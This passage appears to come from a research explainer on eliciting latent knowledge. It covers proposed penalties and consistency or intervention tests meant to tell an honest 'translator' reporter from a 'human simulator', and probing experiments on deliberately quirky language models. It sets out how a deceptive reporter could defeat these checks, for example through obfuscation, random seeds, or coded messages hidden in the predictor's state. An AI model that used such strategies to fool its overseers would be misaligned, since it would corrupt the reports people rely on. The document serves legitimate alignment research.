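A penalty on time alone can also favor a reporter that stores the answers to the training questions in a table, which may be the fastest way to answer them but is useless for any new video. To prevent this, developers have to penalize size as well, and if the translator is much larger than the simulator, the size penalty can cancel its advantage in speed. Developers also have to decide how to weight the two penalties, and there is no known rule for doing so. Counting the logic gates in the reporter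 avoids that choice, since a stored table needs gates too, but nobody has shown that the resulting balance between size and time favors the translator.

### Dependence on late variables

The predictor computes the predicted footage last. A direct translator should be able to answer using only the earlier variables that represent the diamond itself, so a reporter that uses the predicted footage to locate the diamond is suspicious.

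Christiano and colleagues built on this idea with a penalty that counts both the reporter's own computation and all the computation behind the activations it reads. This resembles attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the one attached to the earliest layer. Penalizing only the predictor's computation would not work, because a reporter could read only the inputs and redo all of the predictor's reasoning without penalty.

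The pseudocode combines both penalties. The predictor draws its latent state *z* one variable at a time, each from the earlier variables and a random number. The reporter receives only the random numbers ε, the first part of the video and the actions, not *z* itself. It can recompute any variable in *z* from these, but it must first compute everything that comes before that variable. *R* is the total time the reporter takes.

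Suppose that a robber puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and steals the diamond in minute 5, and that the picture tears in minute 60. Someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room. The translator can answer "no" after computing the first five minutes. The simulator has to compute all sixty, because what a person will believe depends on whether the picture ever tears. Both answers are correct, but the translator's takes much less computation.

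The counterexample changes the order of events so that a very competent robber first tampers with the camera, making it show a diamond whatever happens, and later steals the diamond only if no one can notice. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is not yet settled. A reporter penalized for taking longer can stop there and answer "yes". In general, it stops as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be in the room or that a person will believe it is. Because the training examples have correct labels, this rule doesn't increase the answer loss, and it lowers the penalty if it ever saves time on those examples.

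This reporter is closer to honest than a plain human simulator. It searches for arguments about the diamond itself, so it has to identify which of the predictor's variables represent the diamond. It goes wrong because it also uses a shortcut. Christiano and colleagues hope to separate the translation from the shortcut with imitative generalization, which searches for information that people can use. People with AI help would play the training game, including the penalty, as well as they could, while the search looked for the information that helped them most. If translation is part of the best strategy, the search should find a translator along with the shortcuts. People could then drop the shortcuts and use the translator to answer honestly. This plan requires penalties good enough that a typical bad reporter relies on translation internally, and Christiano and colleagues put the chance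 of improving the penalties that much at less than 50%. It also requires the search to learn such strategies about as efficiently as gradient descent does.

### Working with too many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, and its answers would be nonsense with a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents these in the same way. A penalty could therefore grow with the number of predictors that a reporter works with, for instance as its logarithm.

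Nobody can count these predictors directly, so Christiano and colleagues estimate how hard it is to find one. For a predictor with parameters θ, let *C*(θ) be the loss that a person would assign to the reporter's answers about footage that this predictor generates, and let *F*(θ) = *C*(θ) + ‖θ‖². Gradient descent starts at the real predictor θₚ and searches for an alternative θₐ that makes *F* as small as possible. The penalty on a reporter with parameters θᵣ is

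*R* = *F*(θₚ) − *F*(θₐ) + ‖θᵣ‖².

A translator works only with the real predictor, so the search finds nothing smaller and the first two terms cancel. A simulator works with a tiny predictor as well, so it pays for nearly the whole size of the real one. The justification is that a translator's parameters do double duty. They define the reporter, and they also contain a lot of information about the predictor. A full search at every training step would be too expensive, so the alternative predictor would train alongside the real one. (The person's checks have to be strict. A predictor that is certain nothing ever happens is very small, and answers about its footage are easy to make plausible.)

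To work with only one predictor, a bad reporter can store a description of the real predictor, compare a few random parts of it with the predictor it has been given, and output nonsense if they differ. The description is itself penalized, though, so the reporter gains nothing over a plain simulator. It can instead store only the *size* of the real predictor and output nonsense whenever the given predictor is smaller. The search then finds no smaller alternative, so storing one number is enough to avoid the penalty for having one.

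The table extends the invented example to 120 layers and a predictor that takes 500,000 bits to describe. It counts the tiny alternative predictor and the stored number as zero bits.

| Reporter | Own size (bits) | Charge for working with smaller predictors (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,200,000 | 0 | 1,200,000 |
| Plain simulator | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
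| Simulator that stores the predictor | 1,500,000 | 0 | 1,500,000 |
| Simulator that stores the predictor's size | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The trick in the last row works because the formula depends only on the *smallest* predictor that the reporter works with. A better penalty is the number of bits needed to identify the real predictor *M* among all the predictors *M*′ that the reporter works with, or −log₂ Pr(*M*′ = *M* | the reporter works with *M*′). There are about 2^500,000 possible predictors of the stored size, so the penalty for a reporter that checks only the size would again be 500,000 bits.

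With this repair, the preference flips at 150 layers instead of 100. If each new layer also added at least 10,000 bits to the predictor's description, the simulator's penalty would grow at least as fast as the translator's size, and the preference would never flip. The remaining counterexample is a predictor that is enormous but simple to describe. A model of low-level physics could be like this, since the same few laws apply to a huge number of atoms. New layers would then increase the translator's penalty but add almost nothing to the simulator's.

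A predictor like that would still have to describe the people in its world, and human psychology is complex, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this complexity is enough to make the penalty work. A simulator contains as much information about the human part of the predictor as a translator does, so the translator can gain an advantage only from the rest of the predictor. They see more promise in cases where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they take to be typical.

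### Limits on what the reporter can read

Several entrants for the ELK prizes wanted to restrict the reporter's access to the predictor so that the reporter could not reconstruct the footage. They reasoned that this would block a simulator, which needs the footage, but not a translator. The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to each way of choosing what to show the reporter.

If the reporter chooses which activations to read and is penalized for each one, it can lower its penalty in the case of the competent robber by predicting what a person will believe. A few activations about the camera are enough for that, while determining where the diamond is takes more. Developers could instead train a second model to predict the footage from the activations the reporter reads, and penalize the reporter when that model succeeds. But a reporter may be able to predict what a person will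 conclude without having enough information to reconstruct each frame.

Another option is to choose in advance, for each question, a small set of activations that the reporter can read. This would work for a predictor that simulates space point by point, because the same activations would always hold the facts about the pedestal. It would fail for a predictor that builds up a list of statements in an internal language as it processes a video. The statement about the diamond might be third on the list for one video and five-hundredth for another, so a reporter limited to fixed positions would often miss it.

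Developers could also give many reporters random subsets of the activations, hoping that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, almost every subset that allows translation may also allow simulation.

A more flexible proposal is to train a compressor, a model that reduces the predictor's state to a short summary. The summary must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, and be either as short as possible or too limited for another model to recover the footage from it. But the compressor can simulate human judgment itself, by working out from the footage what a person would believe about each question and encoding only those beliefs as briefly as possible. Such a summary contains no information about the footage beyond the answers. It is also shorter than any summary that the reporter would have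 to translate into human terms, because it omits everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

This counterexample relies on more pessimistic assumptions than the others. The obvious way to compute the best encoding requires going through every possible world, which no real model could do. The Alignment Research Center accepts that requiring compression seems to make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed, and it is unsure whether the cheating compressor is feasible. In practice, it expects the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others. That would be better than a pure simulator, but developers would have to find out which method produced each answer.

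### Looking for a model of people inside the reporter

Since a human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, developers could search the reporter for one. They might train a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, or measure how much they have to change the reporter before it predicts people well. They would then penalize the reporter for being useful for predicting people. To avoid penalizing it for answering well, they would test predictions of human behavior that the reporter never had to produce, such as guesses in cases where people were too unsure to supply a label.

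The counterexample is an obfuscated simulator. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but others can't understand or adapt its inner workings. Cryptographers widely think a very strong form is possible, in which the rewritten program is useful only for running as is. Weaker forms would be enough here. The second model could not extract any knowledge of people from such a reporter, and untangling the reporter could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. So a low score on the test would not distinguish an obfuscated simulator from a translator. The Alignment Research Center gives the same reply to two entrants who wanted to penalize a reporter if a small change would make it work with many predictors.

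Obfuscation makes the simulator larger. If it tripled the simulator's size in the invented example to 3,000,000 bits, the translator would stay smaller up to 300 layers. The penalty would also fall on honest reporters, because people will want to ask what a guard believes or what a robber intends, and a reporter that can translate the predictor's knowledge of such things is useful for predicting people.

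### Training reporters in a chain

The penalties so far compare finished reporters. Developers could instead train a series of predictors, *M*₁ to *M*ₙ, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each, and penalize only the change from one reporter to the next. For a weak predictor with simple concepts, direct translation may well be the simplest way to answer, so the first reporter would be honest. Each later reporter would need only a small update to stay honest but a large one to become a simulator. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in ordinary training will remain so.

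This would solve the problem in the invented example. If each new predictor adds one layer, an honest update takes 10,000 bits and a switch to simulation takes 1,000,000, so the honest update takes fewer bits at both the hundredth and the thousandth step.

The argument depends on predictors changing gradually, and the Alignment Research Center describes one that does not. A predictor for the Game of Life might start by tracking objects and later develop a second method that tracks cells, with no intermediate method. Its predictions could still change smoothly if it averaged the two methods and gave the new one very little weight at first. The reporter cannot change gradually, because to stay honest it needs a complete second dictionary as soon as the new method appears. If that dictionary takes 2,000,000 bits and a simulator takes 1,000,000, the penalty favors adding a simulator for whatever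 the new method represents. The reporter would then translate knowledge held in the old form and imitate people about the rest, and it would pass any test that drew only on the old form.

The predictor might learn to convert between its own methods, for example to simulate an important region cell by cell and the rest as objects. The reporter could then reuse that conversion. The Alignment Research Center replies that in the cases it worries about, converting is more complex than either method, so the predictor would probably gain more from improving the new method until it could drop the old one.

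### Whether simulation really has a fixed cost

Nearly every counterexample above assumes that as the predictor grows, the penalty on translation rises while the penalty on simulation stays the same. Christiano and colleagues estimated neither penalty for a trained network, so the plausibility of each part of the assumption matters.

They admit that the layers of physics are not a realistic example, and that translating them could not keep getting harder forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think other mismatches between human and machine concepts could have the same effect, and that existing networks already look complex enough inside that translating them might also be complex. They add that the messiness of real predictors could delay the failure. As a deliberately oversimplified example, they suggest that a method that works in theory up to a billion parameters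 might work in practice up to a trillion, since most of a real model's parameters would not belong to one unified model of the world.

The simulator may need fewer bits than the counterexamples assume, because it can reuse the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the reporter together with the predictor. Language models are the clearest case of such reuse. If it reduced simulation to 50,000 bits in the invented example, the model favored by the penalty would change at 5 layers. Hiding the predictor's model of people from the reporter would not prevent simulation, because the reporter could still learn its own using the full 1,000,000 bits.

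The strongest reason to doubt the assumption is that the simulator has to match whoever wrote the labels. Simulating a person who has only watched the footage may well take a fixed model size and amount of computation. But if AI assistants keep teaching the labelers what the predictor has learned, the simulator has to learn it too, so its size and computation grow with the predictor's knowledge. Better labels could therefore make a size or time penalty more effective. The Alignment Research Center points out that this works only if the extra complexity also matters for predicting the training labels. If the labels seldom depend on what the labelers learned most recently, a much simpler simulator will fit them nearly as well.

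## Counterfactual and consistency tests of the explaining model

Developers can also test a reporter by comparing its answers across two situations that differ in a known way, across many situations, or in one situation before and after a change to the predictor's state. They hope that a direct translator's answers will follow the facts and be consistent with each other, and that a human simulator's will not.

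### Rewarding answers that depend on hidden facts

Suppose two runs of the vault produce identical footage, but in one the diamond stays on its pedestal, and in the other a thief hacks the camera and steals the diamond. The predictor's activations and the translator's answers differ between the runs, but the simulator's answers stay the same. Several ELK prize entrants therefore wanted to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state does.

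The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the activations as a random seed, a number a computer uses to generate random-looking choices. Like a simulator, it estimates how likely each course of events would seem to a person who saw the footage. It then uses the seed to pick one with that probability and answers as if it had happened. If a person would give tampering a probability of 10%, the reporter describes tampering in about a tenth of the runs with that footage, whether or not any took place. In the easy training examples people are certain, so every draw gives the right answer and the loss doesn't rise.

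This random-seed reporter can score better than the translator. Suppose the reward is the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, of the answers to a yes-or-no question about a given piece of footage, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are. If thieves hacked the camera in 1% of the runs with this footage, the translator's answers have an entropy of 0.08 bits. If a person would estimate the chance of hacking at 10%, the random-seed reporter gets 0.47 bits. A plain simulator gets zero. Reading a seed takes almost no extra parameters or time, so wherever simulation is simpler and faster than translation, seeded simulation is too.

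One entry tried to reward only sensitivity to things the footage doesn't show. It uses gradients, which list how much an output changes for a small change in each input. Let *A* be the gradient of the reporter's answer, and *O* the gradient of the predicted footage, both with respect to the probabilities that the predictor gives to events. The method removes from *A* every component that lies in a direction that affects the footage, and calls what remains *A*⊥. The penalty is

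*R* = ‖*A*‖ / ‖*A*⊥‖.

Suppose two numbers describe the predictor's state, and only the first affects the footage. A reporter with gradient (1, 0) has no gradient left after the removal, so its penalty is infinite. A reporter with gradient (0, 1) gets the minimum penalty of 1, and one with (1, 1) gets about 1.4.

The entrants argued that a random seed would not defeat this penalty. The penalty applies to the reporter's full probability distribution, so sampling from that distribution would not lower it, and distorting the distribution would move the answers away from the labels. But the reporter could distort the distribution only on questions where people are unsure, which have no labels. The ratio also ignores scale. A simulator that is certain of its answer hardly reacts to small changes in the footage, so its gradient might be (0.001, 0). Adding a meaningless dependence of 0.01 on the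 second number would lower its penalty to 1.005, almost as low as a translator's.

The entrants were more worried about a reporter that uses the predictor's model of people. If that model is separate from the part of the predictor that computes the footage, the reporter's answers would depend mostly on activations that don't affect the footage.

A sensitivity reward would be enough if translating the predictor's state were the easiest way to make answers vary with it. Otherwise, the reward has to distinguish information from noise. One way to do this is to have a second model try to use the answers, which is the idea behind natural language autoencoders.

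### Consistency across many inputs

A human simulator gives the answer for each video that would convince a person who saw only that video, so its answers to different videos may be inconsistent. For example, two runs might have nearly identical actions and footage, except that tampering is obvious in one of them. If the reporter describes tampering only in that run, it is probably reporting what people can detect.

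Christiano and colleagues turn this into a penalty. Developers pick a quantity and list its possible values, then run the predictor on many situations and ask the reporter for the value in each. A person judges how implausible the resulting distribution of answers would be if the predictor were good and the reporter honest, and this judgment sets the penalty. Choosing quantities at random would be inefficient, so developers would search for ones likely to expose a dishonest reporter.

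Their worked example concerns correlations. In one set of runs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems wrong. Some of these runs include an innocent-looking action, repeatedly reading one memory location, which can corrupt nearby memory and help disable the camera. The predictor has learned this and assigns tampering a 49% probability when the action occurs. A person can notice the action but doesn't know what it does, so they still assign tampering a 1% probability. When the action occurs, the diamond therefore looks safe about 50% of the time, while a person would expect 2%.

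A simulator has to explain all this apparent safety using the person's probabilities. A person would find tampering and a successful defense equally good explanations, and would not need both. The simulator therefore reports each in about a quarter of the runs with the action, but hardly ever reports both in the same run.

| Reporter | Tampering | Successful defense | Both, if the two were independent | Both, as reported |
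|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The two events might also exclude each other in reality, for example if the vault has the resources for only one. But whenever the diamond looks safe more often than people expect, the simulator makes the correlation more negative than the translator does, and developers could penalize that difference.

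Christiano and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory to explain why such checks might be hard to fool. In this result, a weak verifier questions powerful but untrustworthy provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing answer using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it can't convince the verifier of anything that the verifier couldn't have checked with that much memory. Two provers who can't communicate are like suspects questioned in separate rooms. Their answers have to match although neither knows what the other was asked, and in general they can't find false answers that always match, even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy on a much wider class of problems than with a single prover.

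A reporter's runs on different videos are like provers in separate rooms, because each run receives one video and no information about which others the developers will compare it with. The analogy is incomplete because nobody has proved that questions about a vault will probably expose false stories, as has been proved for the verifier's questions in complexity theory. The person asking about the vault also has some false beliefs.

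### Looking consistent

A reporter trained on these checks has to pass every comparison that a person can make, instead of just convincing a person about one video. Christiano and colleagues call this the "look consistent game". A bad reporter could play it by starting from the simulator's probabilities and searching for combinations, such as memory reads, tampering and defense, where simulation would produce a suspicious correlation. It would then shift its answers to offset that correlation, without changing what they imply about the footage, and repeat this for enough combinations to lower its total loss.

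Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists. If none did, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people usually also need something like a preference for simple theories that have worked before to choose between consistent stories. Friedl and colleagues' theorem supports this suspicion, since a check that compares only answers is still feedback on behavior. So these checks can help only if cheating takes more computation than honesty.

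Most of the computation needed for cheating depends only on the human's model of the world, so it doesn't increase as the predictor grows. But the reporter also needs information about where people are wrong, such as whether the diamond looks safe more or less often than they expect. Running the predictor many times to get this information would be too slow, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human's Bayes net has *N* nodes, the intermediate model has 2*N* and the predictor has 10¹²*N*, and if computation is proportional to size, a million runs of the intermediate model take two millionths of the computation of one run of the predictor.

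A model only twice the size of the human's might not find many of the errors that one a trillion times larger finds. But it doesn't need to find them all, because people will mostly notice the largest discrepancies. It also doesn't need to model their causes. In the memory example, a small model could fake the correlation by learning from examples that the diamond looks safe unusually often after repeated reads, without learning anything about memory corruption.

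A bad reporter may even look more consistent than an honest one. People are wrong about some correlations, so an honest reporter will sometimes seem implausible when it reports the real ones, while a reporter trained to seem plausible can avoid this. A heavier penalty for inconsistency would then favor the bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this problem rules out the whole approach.

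Consistency checks would work only if honest answers received the lowest possible penalty and cheating required computation that grows with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues think it is quite possible that such a check exists, and they consider their own argument against it far from conclusive. As with the penalty on running time, it may be enough for the best reporter merely to contain a translator.

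Some checks that are easier to run have the same weakness. Developers could train many reporters on different data and keep those that agree with the rest. This helps only if some of them are already translators, and simulators would tend to agree with one another because they imitate the same people. Developers could also hide random parts of the input, so that a simulator has to guess whether the person saw a revealing clue. But a simulator can give the best answer under that uncertainty, and it can treat a question's presence in training as evidence that the person was confident about the answer.

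### Why the answers are consistent

Two reporters can be equally consistent for different reasons. People expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. The translator's answers have this pattern because the predictor's computation has it. In a simple case, one neuron might represent the diamond at minute 10 and another the diamond at minute 11, with a strong connection between them. The simulator's answers have the pattern because the simulator searches for a story a person would find coherent.

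In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about exploiting this difference. Training would search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, meaning a way to verify that its answers fit together without simply running it on many inputs. Developers could then prefer short reasons, or reasons based on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter.

A third option is to treat the reason as evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the predictor's concepts with the human's. Developers would estimate

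Pr(finding this reason | *H*) / Pr(finding this reason | a random reporter)

and accept *H* if the ratio is large enough to outweigh how improbable *H* was to begin with. For a simulator the ratio should be low, since a procedure that searches for coherent stories will produce them whether or not *H* is true.

All of this requires a definition of a reason that a computer can work with, which Christiano and colleagues did not have. Meanwhile, experimenters have looked for what language models represent as true by using a far simpler kind of consistency, which is that a statement and its negation should get opposite answers.

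### Small changes in the world, large changes in the answer

Sam Marks, who received the largest award ($20,000) in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. In one example, a robber raises a screen that shows the camera a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, so the tenth takes just under 2 milliseconds. If the camera takes 500 frames a second, the screen can now go up between two frames, and the footage shows nothing unusual.

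The room is almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts. The translator reports the theft both times. The simulator reports it on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth it reports that the diamond is safe. This jump can happen because a simulator works backwards from footage to events, and the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous.

A regularizer could take pairs of situations in which the predictor's activations are close together and penalize the reporter if its answers are far apart. Developers could restrict the penalty to questions whose answers people expect to vary smoothly, such as the position and orientation of an object.

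The penalty relies on nearby activations representing similar worlds, and the Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor for which this fails. Suppose the predictor describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is on the pedestal" greatly changes the world described while barely changing the description. A translator's answers would then change abruptly between nearby activations, and a simulator's answers might well be more continuous.

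Developers might train the predictor to use a smoother representation, for example one in which the footage varies continuously with the activations, or in which the activations change gradually over time. Nobody knows whether such a representation exists in general. Even if it does, small physical differences can have large effects. A slight change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it rolls over a hill or back down, so honest answers about its position a few seconds later must also jump. The simulator's extra jumps occur only near the limit of what the camera can detect. If the data contain few such cases, these extra jumps may add less to the penalty than the jumps that honest answers require.

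The approach lacks a measure of distance between worlds under which the translator is smoother than the simulator. Taylor and coauthors had earlier proposed learning a measure under which worlds change slowly over time and nearby worlds respond similarly to every input. Christiano and colleagues liked the intuition but could not turn it into a method.

### Changing the predictor's state

Abram Demski's proposal tests a reporter by intervening in the predictor. It comes from an account of meaning that Demski discusses in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022). On this account, a model matches the thing it describes if a change to one has the same consequences as the corresponding change to the other. In a computer model of a hurricane, for instance, changing the number for air pressure at one place should affect the rest of the simulation much as a real change in pressure would affect the storm.

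Looking for this match directly in the predictor's computation fails if the predictor reasons backwards. For example, a predictor might see an empty pedestal and infer a burglary from it, although the burglary happened first. The test therefore has to examine what the predictor would infer if something were different. To set this up, Demski has the reporter both answer questions and determine how to change the predictor so that it reasons as if an answer had been different.

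The test runs as follows:

1. Run the predictor on a situation, giving a state *z*, and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question *Q* and a different answer *A*, at random or on a person's suggestion.
3. Find the smallest change δ for which the reporter, given the state *z* + δ, answers *A* to *Q*.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed variables.
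5. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state, each one separately and without mentioning the change.
6. Have a person judge whether its answers are plausible given *A*, and penalize it if they aren't.

Suppose the original answer is that the vault door is closed, and the test changes it to open. With a direct translator, the change affects the predictor's variables for the door. In the recomputed state, a draft might come in or an alarm might go off, but earlier events stay the same. With a human simulator, the change has to affect the footage, since the simulator's answer depends only on the footage and the actions in *z*. Given footage of an open door, the simulator infers what a person would, perhaps that someone stole the key. The person running the test knows that the door is open only because the test opened it, so this false inference counts against the reporter.

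Earlier attempts to make labelers know more than the simulator had to stage real tampering, and a better simulator could work out what the operator had done. Here the person knows a fact about the situation because they chose it, however complicated the rest is. People can still misjudge the consequences, especially if the predictor understands causes better than they do. Demski suggests averaging the penalty over several causal theories, weighted by how probable people find them, so that a reporter that fits only improbable theories would do badly.

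### Non-local reporters and fake interventions

The test is easiest to apply if the reporter is *local*, meaning that each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, because developers then know which variables to change. But a predictor that keeps a running list of statements has no fixed place for facts about the diamond. It may also record the same fact in several forms, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "the pedestal bears the diamond's weight". The smallest change that alters one answer might reverse only the first statement. If recomputation doesn't correct the second, a translator will faithfully report both, and the test will penalize it for contradicting itself.

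Non-locality also makes it easier for a bad reporter to cheat. The reporter can designate part of the predictor's state as a signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person who has seen the footage. If something has changed the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the door is open", and simulates the same person answering questions under that supposition.

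With this reporter, step 3 finds the wrong change. Writing a short message into the signal alters the state far less than realistically changing the door and everything connected with it, so the search for the smallest change selects the message. The reporter's later answers then fit the supposition as well as a person could make them, and the reporter passes. The procedure was supposed to withhold information about the intervention from the reporter, but the message now provides it.

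Demski also described this cheat, and found it suspicious that the bad reporter always reads the same part of the state to learn about interventions, whereas a translator reads different parts for different questions. Developers could penalize this, but a reporter could get around the penalty by spreading its message across the whole state.

Adding random noise after the change might erase the message, but a message with enough repetition survives noise, and noise may harm an honest reporter more. Also limiting the size of the change would leave less room for repetition, which works if honest changes are small. But if the predictor is non-local, an honest change may have to alter so many variables that any limit loose enough to allow it also allows a message repeated enough to survive the noise.

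Developers could also have one reporter make the change and another answer the questions, so that the second lacks the first one's code. Training might still lead both to the same code, or produce a reporter that can break the other's. If the pair fails a test, developers can't tell which reporter is the simulator, so they have to penalize both, which favors pairs that cooperate. Compressing the state between the two reporters would remove messages that are irrelevant to the prediction, but a message hidden in details that affect the prediction could survive.

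Demski's test would therefore work if the predictor's facts have known locations and no reporter can pass itself a message more easily than it can make an honest change. The first condition holds for a predictor that simulates space point by point, because developers could specify which variables may change for a question about the door. The second is harder to guarantee because it requires ruling out every possible code. Making codes hard to use might be enough in practice, though not in the worst case.

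Developers can change a language model's prompt and observe what the model does, instead of editing its activations. But in Anthropic's tests of this kind, the outputs of interpretability tools almost never stated which part of the prompt caused the behavior.

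## Experiments in which the human answer and the truth differ

To find out whether a training method produces a model that reports its own computation or one that simulates human judgment, researchers need questions on which a person's answer differs from the truth, and they need to know both. Such questions are hard to find because people who know the truth usually give it as their answer. Most experiments therefore create the difference deliberately.

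### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, each on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. With Bob in the prompt, a model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 45 + 32 = 77 and accepts 45 + 32 = 87. It also places a city in the northern hemisphere if the city lies east of Greenwich, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south.

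The quirky model is the predictor here, and the reporter is a *linear probe*. A probe multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight, adds up the results, and treats a high total as "true". Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. Similarly, a reporter trained on easy vault footage could become a direct translator or a human simulator. On Bob's questions, the correct answer and the model's output differ.

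They also sorted the questions by difficulty, which for sums meant the size of the smaller number. In the main test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This represents a developer who can check only easy answers and whose model is untruthful on some of the harder ones.

The score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The share of the performance gap that a probe recovers is

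(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling averaged 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

| Probe | Gap recovered, Alice to Bob | Gap recovered, Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
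|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 66% | 54% |
| Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) | 66% | 54% |

A contrast pair is two copies of a question, one with each of the two possible answers appended. The last two methods, CCS and CRC, use these pairs to find a direction in the activations. CCS looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores, and CRC takes the direction along which the difference between their activations varies most across pairs. Both methods use truth labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true".

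Methods that need no labels did worse when Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including Bob's. The share of the gap they recovered on Bob's hard questions fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for CRC, even though being able to train on questions that nobody can answer ought to be an advantage. Results also varied widely around the averages. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 92% of the gap on the sentiment of product reviews but 40% on science questions.

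Probes trained only on Alice's contexts mostly kept tracking the truth in Bob's contexts when they were applied to middle layers, but on later layers they sometimes switched to Bob's answer. The later layers still encoded the truth. In the final layer, a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. The probes that switched had learned something else that fit their training labels.

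Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe gets at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. If the best layer scores 0.96 on Alice's easy questions, the first layer to score at least 0.937 qualifies. Developers could apply this rule without any of Bob's questions. The rule is similar to, but cruder than, the penalty on late variables that Christiano and colleagues proposed. It works here presumably because the model computes the answer before adapting it to the character.

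### VINC-S

A team at EleutherAI, the open-source research group behind the quirky models, tried to improve on CCS by adding more of the properties that truth should have. The method's name, VINC-S, stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It starts from several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation, and searches for the direction **w**, of length 1, that maximizes

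**w**ᵀ(α*A*_var + β*A*_inv + γ*A*_neg + σ*A*_sup)**w**.

The loss is the negative of this quantity. Each matrix *A* summarizes how the activations vary, and the four weights set how much each property counts. Below, *x*⁺ is the average activation over all paraphrases of a statement, and *x*⁻ is the average over paraphrases of its negation.

| Term | Matrix | What it should rule out |
|---|---|---|
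| Variance (α) | Cov(*x*⁺) + Cov(*x*⁻) | A probe that gives every statement nearly the same score |
| Paraphrase invariance (β) | Minus the average covariance among paraphrases of one statement | A probe that reacts to wording |
| Negation consistency (γ) | −Cov(*x*⁺, *x*⁻) − Cov(*x*⁻, *x*⁺) | A probe that reacts to something a statement shares with its negation, such as its topic |
| Supervision (σ) | Covariance of two points, the average true and the average false example | A probe that ignores the available labels |

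The best **w** is the eigenvector of the combined matrix with the largest eigenvalue. A computer can find it directly, whereas CCS can give different results from different random starting points. VINC-S includes two older methods as special cases. With only the supervision term, it becomes the difference-in-means probe. With equal weights on variance and negation consistency and no other terms, it becomes CRC, because Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2Cov(*a*, *b*). Maximizing the variance of the difference therefore favors directions where each version varies a lot and the two vary in opposite ways.

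The team trained VINC-S on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. The best settings scored an AUROC of 0.648, averaged over all layers with a uniform frame around the paraphrases, compared with 0.63 for plain difference in means and 0.611 for CRC. These settings all included variance and left out negation consistency, which hurt performance. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. At the earliest informative layer, almost any setting that included variance worked. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful, though it thinks invariance might be more useful for future, more capable models.

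Even a clear success would have left the main problem unsolved. Invariance and negation consistency rule out probes that react to the surface features of a sentence, but a human simulator can pass both tests because human answers can also be consistent, as Bob's are about Sydney. Consistency penalties for reporters in general have the same limitation.

### The same tests on newer models

Mallen and colleagues also trained detectors to flag answers the model reached in an abnormal way. They fitted a normal distribution to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged examples far from its center. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But every normal example contained the name Alice and every abnormal one Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognizing the name.

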